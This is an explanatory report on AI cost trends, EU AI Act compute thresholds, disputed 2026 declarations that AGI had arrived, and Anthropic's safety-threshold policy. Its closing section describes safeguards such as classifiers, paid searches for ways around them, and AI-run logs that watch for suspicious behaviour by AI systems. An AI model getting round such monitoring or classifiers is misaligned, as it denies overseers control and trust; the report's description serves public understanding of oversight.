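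- Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied token prices by market tier. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, so it fell by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 per year. Du also reports a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026. That works out to a factor of nearly three per year, probably because it compares expensive early models with the cheapest recent ones.

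The claims that the price of AI falls 1.6-fold a year and that it falls 900-fold a year can both be true, because they hold different things fixed. The 900-fold figure also comes from the most extreme of many milestones.

The price of a completed task depends on three things:

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

A pair of OpenAI models shows how these can move in different directions. The blog post gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays Epoch AI's results for a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens on them at a high reasoning setting and got about 27% right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got the same 27% at a low setting with 5 million tokens. OpenAI's list prices were $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2. Ignoring the small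 cost of feeding in the questions gives:

| | o4-mini, April 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $4.40 | $14.00 | 3.2 times higher |
| Tokens used | 43 million | 5 million | 8.6 times lower |
| Price of the whole test | $189 | $70 | 2.7 times lower |

The list price per token tripled while the number of tokens used fell almost ninefold, so neither figure alone shows how the price of the result changed. That price fell 2.7-fold in eight months, or about 4.4-fold per year. This rate is below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but neither of these models was necessarily the cheapest that could reach 27% at the time.

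None of these figures is the provider's own cost. Projections used by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40%, which implies that it spent about $2.7 billion on computing to earn $4.5 billion from customers. It could have cut its prices by 40% and still paid for that computing. The cut would have appeared as progress in every index of token prices, even though the technology had not changed. Illumina had similar freedom in setting the prices of its reagents.

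A provider's costs can also rise while the technology improves. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's computing costs reached 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They had been about 48% in the second quarter. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the squeeze on its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing contracts at higher prices. A company that needs computing power quickly may therefore pay more for the same chips. The computing costs include research as well as serving customers, so the percentages don't give the cost of a token.

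Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing is getting much cheaper per unit, but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Customers also tend to move to better models instead of buying last year's performance at a discount. Gundlach and colleagues observe that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. Record scores and falling prices usually belong to different models, though a newspaper reader who sees both in the same week may assume they describe the same one.

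### What counts toward a legal limit on training compute?

Lawmakers have to draw a similar boundary when they regulate models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet additional safety duties.

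The Act's preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the count, as activities meant to improve the model's capabilities. On that wording, an experiment whose only product is knowledge would presumably stay out, even if the developer could not have built the model without it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle some further cases, though they are not legally binding:

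- If a developer makes a smaller model by distillation (training it on a larger model's output) or by quantization (storing its parameters less precisely), the larger model's compute counts too, as the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. Otherwise a company could train one enormous model, sell only a compact copy and report almost no compute.
- A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
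- A model normally counts as general-purpose at all only above 10^23 operations. The Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows, so the final version dropped models between the two figures from the presumption.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a cost estimate can depend on which costs are counted. The first two rows of this table follow from DeepSeek's published numbers. The third is hypothetical and assumes that final training runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied.

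| What is counted | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| V3's pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the additional training for R1 | About 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| All research computing, in proportion to spending | 1.5 to 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The third row is probably too high because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If experiments performed half as many operations per dollar, the range would be 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^25, and V3 could fall on either side of the threshold.

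There are good reasons to leave experiments out. One experiment may inform several models, so a developer would have to divide its compute among them arbitrarily. Developers must also send the Commission their estimate and the method behind it, as PPC Land reported, and the log of one training run is much easier to check than two years of research. The law is also about what a model can do, and failed experiments make a model more expensive without making it more dangerous.

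But the operations that do count toward the Act's threshold are an imperfect guide to ability. Llama 3.1 405B must have used at least 1.6 × 10^25 operations, even if its chips averaged only 15% of their top speed, which puts it above the threshold. V3 performs at least as well but is well below the threshold, so the Act presumes that the less efficient of these two similar models is the riskier one.

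Epoch AI argues that reasoning training probably now adds more ability per operation than other kinds of training, which weakens any rule that adds all operations together. For example, R1's additional training took about 5% as many GPU hours as V3's training, yet it turned V3 into a model comparable to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. If another company had done this additional training, the training would have been far below the one-third limit, and the guidelines would not have treated that company as the provider of a new model.

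The Act lets a developer above the line argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact warrant it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, which would include the original V3 and R1.

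## On what grounds was AGI declared to have arrived in 2026?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had been achieved in March 2026 and again in September. Three days before Huang's second declaration, Greg Brockman closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Later that month, the research firm Forrester also declared that AGI had arrived. Only Forrester used its own definition. Huang used an interviewer's definition in March, and neither he nor Brockman gave one in September.

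### A company worth $1 billion

In the week of March 23, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman asked whether that might happen within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Huang added that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever", so an AI would pass even if its company reached that value and then collapsed.

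This test is unusually easy to check, since an AI either has built such a company or hasn't. But Huang was describing what AI could do, not an existing company. According to TechSpot, he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular system of AI agents, and speculated about what it might lead to.

The test also has little to do with generality. Almost no one has founded a billion-dollar company, so nearly everyone would fail, while an AI might pass with a single app that happened to become popular. Kahn notes that few AI researchers would accept the definition, because most think AGI requires a wide range of mental skills. Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

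### Brockman's "AGI era"

Brockman's closing line on September 3 was stronger than his other remarks to reporters. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", according to Fried. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

He was vaguer still in an interview he recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said he thought that either Astra or the model just before or after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all."

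His main ground was computer use, the ability to operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Until recently, an AI could use a program only if someone had written software to connect the two, and many programs do not allow such connections. A model that can read the screen and click could in principle use any program that a person can. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had this in mind in November 2015, before the company had properly started.

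That is a reasonable argument about generality, because one skill gives access to most of the work that people do at a desk. The argument is weaker on performance. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks that gives credit for partly finished work, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The second score is more than double that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still leaves most of the test undone.

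### Did OpenAI make a formal declaration?

Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI itself had called Astra AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the company as saying that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Android Authority wrote that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI". The Next Web gave both impressions within four days. It covered the launch in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), then reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that OpenAI's official account had not used the term.

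OpenAI's launch post supports the narrower reading. It calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but in the body of the post, "AGI" appears only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. Siegler reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources and thought a declaration would have no significance, though he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

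OpenAI's president gave a personal opinion on AGI at an official press briefing and ended with a line that was certain to make headlines. The company itself did not declare AGI, so it got most of the publicity of a declaration without having to defend a definition.

### Huang's second declaration

On Sunday, September 6, Huang made the claim without his earlier qualifications, writing "AGI has arrived" on X and congratulating OpenAI on Astra. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".

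Huang named no test for AGI, but he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had deleted an earlier version that gave the figure as 300,000. The corrected version was still ambiguous because it also mentioned racks that hold 72 chips each. The Next Web calculated that 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million chips, while 100,000 chips would fill only about 1,400 racks. The figure refers to chips, since OpenAI had already said it used more than 100,000 of them.

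Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang used the same post to announce that 400,000 more chips were coming. That doesn't make him wrong, but he offered no evidence that an independent observer could check. The number of chips used to build a model doesn't measure what the model can do.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that developers would often slow down voluntarily. The two statements are compatible, since someone who believes that AGI has arrived has more reason to be careful with it, but The Next Web presents them as opposite readings of one model.

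### Forrester's published criteria

In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It applied this definition to Astra 13 months later, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* repeats the wording. Forrester expected AGI to arrive in four stages and dated the first, "competent AGI", to between 2026 and 2030.

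Of the four declarations, this is the only one that readers can check against a text the declarer wrote beforehand. It doesn't hold up very well:

- The first stage falls short of the definition. The definition requires acting autonomously across domains, but a system passes stage one if it works within "a specific domain under close supervision". Something that needs close supervision in one domain is neither autonomous nor general.
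- Forrester finds Astra barely over the line on two of its three abilities. It calls the third, collaboration, "the thin leg", and concludes that AGI is here anyway.
- Stage one also calls for carrying out connected tasks over several days. Forrester doesn't say whether Astra can.
- The evidence for tool-building comes from a different run than Forrester implies. It mentions Astra's 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games and the software libraries Astra wrote while playing as if they belonged together. In fact Astra wrote the libraries in a third harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code, as ARC Prize explains.

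Publishing criteria in advance stops a company from tailoring them to a new model, but the criteria may still be easy to meet, and the company itself judges whether its model meets them.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Most of the argument over Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, on which it scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The dispute over harnesses began before Astra existed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on July 29, described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% even though it had solved open problems in mathematics.

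OpenAI looked at Sol's attempts and blamed two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old entries, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

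ARC Prize had kept its harness plain to make models' weaknesses visible and comparisons between companies fair. OpenAI replied that it trains and sells its models with these features switched on, so a test without them measures something no customer uses. ARC Prize accepted part of this. It tested Astra both ways in September and announced that it would publish both kinds of score from then on. The table gives some of Astra's results at different reasoning levels, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars. The Provider Adapter is the harness that keeps reasoning and compacts history.

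| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons in the standard harness, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness. If that setting really switches off hidden reasoning, there is none to preserve, so most of the gap between the two setups at that setting must come from how much of the game's history the model can still use.

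The standard score therefore measures both how well Astra works out a game and how well it decides what to write down for later. The higher Provider Adapter score mostly measures the first. It seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their previous moves.

Many reports mixed scores achieved with and without a harness. OpenAI's launch post puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only Astra's score has a footnote about the harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without the caveat. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still a very large jump over the other two.

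Harnesses raise other models' scores too. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness. That doesn't prove that Opus 5 plays as well as Astra, since a harness with more tools may contribute more to the score. But it weakens the case for singling out Astra for its 99.9%, because an earlier model that nobody had said began a new era could reach about the same score with enough help.

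The headline figure also changed before publication, from 98.6% in a draft of the launch post that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published post. The first figure matches the maximum-effort run in the table, and the second matches the high-effort run. OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort, so it probably switched to that rule after sending the draft. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* found five other numbers in the post that OpenAI altered after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

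### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected that people would still need fewer moves than an AI, even if the AI could eventually finish the games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize called this "a material milestone".

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." Its main reason is that the games are narrow. The same move always has the same result and every game has a fixed goal, neither of which is true of the real world. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. This second condition is debatable, because a person who could remember nothing except a few chosen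 notes would probably play worse too, and ARC Prize did not test people that way.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human-level efficiency in learning any skill, but the comparison depends on which resource is counted. Astra needs fewer moves than people but costs far more. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have bought some 1,470 human attempts. ARC Prize points out that most of that fee pays for a person's time rather than for thinking. If only the brain's energy use is counted, priced as electricity, a human attempt costs 0.067 cents, so the human cost varies by a factor of about 19,000 depending on what is included.

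### One model, seven definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Forlini's paraphrase changes "most" to "all", which matters because no one thinks Astra can do all such work. The Next Web believes Brockman was using another OpenAI definition, "generally smarter than humans", but he didn't say so.

The closest thing to a test of the charter's definition is GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark, in which professionals compare a model's work with an expert's across dozens of occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI did not include GDPval in the Astra launch. The omission doesn't show that Astra scored badly, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than its predecessor, Sol, on a benchmark weighted by economic value. The gap was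 about 80 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's only about 39% of the time.

Google DeepMind, another leading AI developer, has produced two rival approaches, and its co-founder Shane Legg worked on both. *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates performance and breadth separately. A general system at level 1, "emerging", is at least as good as an unskilled person. At level 2, "competent", it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. The paper placed the 2023 version of ChatGPT at level 1 and found no general system at level 2.

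DeepMind's second approach, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which Kahn summarizes, divides thinking into ten faculties, including reasoning, memory, learning and social cognition. A system would have to match the median adult in all ten. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests cover worst, so in March 2026 nobody could have applied the standard in full.

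*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) also uses ten domains, drawn from a well-supported psychological model of human intelligence, and takes a well-educated adult as its standard. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and GPT-5 scored 57% overall. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because a model's parameters don't change when people use it.

Brockman and Hendrycks disagree most clearly about memory. When Stratechery asked whether an AGI must be able to keep learning, Brockman said that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues think devices like scratchpads cover up a missing ability. If they are right, the harness that lifted Astra to 99.9% only compensates for that missing ability, and Astra cannot score more than 90% until it can store new information in its parameters.

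A notebook can replace memory for many purposes, but it is less good at replacing practice, because someone can have written instructions for a skill and still lack the skill. Brockman's view seems right for tasks that last hours or days, but Hendrycks has the stronger argument for a colleague who should get better at the job over a year.

Legg also has a looser definition, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can. Kahn asks which things and which people this means.

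| Definition | What it requires | What is known about Astra | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no GDPval score at launch | Not shown |
| DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | Level 1: as good as an unskilled person. Level 2: as good as the median skilled adult on most tasks | Well above the 2023 ChatGPT that DeepMind put at level 1 | Yes at level 1; undecided at level 2, for want of an agreed list of tasks |
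| DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy | Matches the median adult in all ten faculties | Very strong at reasoning; several faculties lack good tests | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Stores no lasting memories in its parameters | No, if outside notes don't count |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | Does the cognitive things people typically can | Plays unfamiliar games better than most testers; doesn't improve with months of experience | Depends which things count |
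| ARC Prize | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Beats the human baseline for moves in closed games | ARC Prize doesn't claim so |
| Forrester, stage one | Works in one domain under close supervision | Builds tools; learns within a session; collaborates unreliably | Yes, by Forrester's own marking |

The two clear yeses come from the two lowest bars. A model from 2023 had already cleared one of them.

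### How reliable must it be?

None of these definitions specifies how often the system has to succeed. The evaluation group METR has measured how much that matters. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve relating a task's length, measured in human working time, to the model's chance of success. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

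METR's estimates for two models from November 2025 are old by the standards of the field, but they show the effect:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.1 |

At 50% reliability, Opus 4.5 could handle tasks almost twice as long as its competitor could, but at 80% it was slightly behind. Which model was better therefore depended on how reliable it needed to be.

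METR's curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. Each model's two horizons in the table imply a k of about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Extending the curves to 90% reliability gives horizons of about 7 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 12 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. So someone could say that Opus 4.5 can do five hours of skilled work or that it can be trusted with seven minutes of it, depending on whether they require 50% or 90% reliability.

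These figures are imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was from under two hours to more than 20. People also fail at long tasks, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to be perfect. But an employer who replaced a person with a model would care about the second figure at least as much as the first, and the charter's phrase "outperform humans" covers both.

Astra's own results include a smaller example. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's failures had been random, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%, so most of them must have come from tasks it couldn't do. Astra's failures were mostly random errors that retrying fixed. That is real progress, but retrying is only useful to someone who can tell which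 of the four answers is right.

### The case that AGI is here

The fullest argument appeared seven months before Astra, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Chen, Belkin, Bergen and colleagues answer yes. They begin by arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a mind that works like a human one, or abilities beyond any person's. No individual human meets all of those conditions, yet people still call one another intelligent.

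The comment then turns to behavior, which is how people judge intelligence in each other. In a 2025 version of Alan Turing's imitation game, judges chatted by text with a person and a machine, then decided which was which. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Models had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The comment concludes that if a person did such things across so many subjects, nobody would hesitate to call them intelligent.

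Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He said that generality is separate from level of ability, so the first large language models could be general even though they were clumsy, just as a pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of whatever the text is about, so a system trained only for that ends up able to attempt almost anything.

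This position is serious, and Astra's work in mathematics strengthens it. For more than a decade, the best proven result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

But if Chen and colleagues or Agüera y Arcas are right, AGI had already existed for months or years by September 3, and Astra was an improvement to it. OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index of intelligence, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Anyone who dates AGI to Astra has to explain why Fable 5.1, which scored higher, didn't count.

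### The case against

Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His objection is plainly correct about Huang's post. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition and then cited ten harder tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

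Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that Astra matches people at everything. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is plausible, but he didn't give an example. He is also applying a stricter standard than OpenAI's, because a system could fail at something trivial and still outperform people at most paid work.

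Two researchers who helped to establish the term AGI also disagree with Brockman. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and found that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Bach's objection fits ARC Prize's definition, which takes into account how much experience a learner needs. Goertzel's objection is harder to reconcile with the prime-number result, which improved on the specialists' best result.

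The most systematic reply came on September 10, in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society, a research association, compared Astra's results with very different tests that researchers had proposed over the previous 75 years. For Turing's imitation game, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, which a model without a body cannot do. The society found evidence for Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence but no direct evaluation on others.

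The society also warned against crediting one model with another's work. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A stronger internal model had produced the result, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. The society counted the result as evidence of what OpenAI is developing more broadly.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, goes further than the other critics. She asks why economic value should mark the threshold of intelligence, when wages and regulation help determine which work is valuable. She also argues that a high score on a test can establish only that a system does well on that test. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. But that reasoning supports only the more modest conclusion that nobody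 can show whether Astra has reached AGI.

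## What changes when a declaration triggers safety duties or payments?

Some declarations about AI capability have consequences. AI developers have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability, and until April 2026 a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied money and legal rights to the arrival of AGI. Greg Brockman's and Jensen Huang's statements about AGI in September 2026 created no obligations for anyone.

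### How a safety threshold works

A developer sets a safety threshold by describing a dangerous capability in its own policy. It assesses its models against that description and applies the policy's safeguards if it decides that a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one such threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

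Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five.
- There is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" that it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

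Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate needs an 81-fold gain. If computing still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 81 / 3 = 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year.

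Anthropic added the first version of this threshold in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, since overall progress would not be accelerating. It admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

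The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, expected some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. That ability mostly shows that the earlier commitment was weaker than it looked.

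### Anthropic's declaration of November 10

On November 10, 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its prospectus, a document for investors, to declare that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. Anthropic explained that it had relied on its expectations for future models and on its "overall rate of progress", not on observations of the models it already had. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

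The table shows how Anthropic's public position changed. The September entry comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the later entries come from Zinner.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, public version | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on the pace of research is "in line with current trends" |
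| October 26 | Original prospectus | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration in the past |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, on expectations |

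Zinner points out that the last two entries can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

There is a good argument for letting an expectation trigger a safety threshold. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is months old, so safeguards triggered by the scores will come late.

But the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Illumina's $999 was also a forecast, but Illumina listed its costs, so a skeptic could redo the sum with different assumptions. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that here, and without a size or date, it is hard to say what would prove the expectation wrong.

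Under its policy, Anthropic now plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behavior systematically, and improve its internal searches for ways to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the decision.

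Stronger duties depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The November declaration was about the pace of progress and named no model, so it isn't clear whether any model now counts. Even if one does, the duty to delay probably doesn't apply, because a company can rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

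### Is progress at Anthropic twice as fast?

Five days before the declaration, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked for eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

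The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was larger than its scores showed, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

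Unreleased models also affect the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could argue there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The threshold is a factor of 2, which lies well inside METR's interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The baselines also differ, because METR compared the past year with the average pace of the preceding 19 months or so, while the policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace without much help from AI. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too high, which makes its ratio too low. If there was a fast stretch before that, the policy's baseline would be higher than the average and the ratio would fall.

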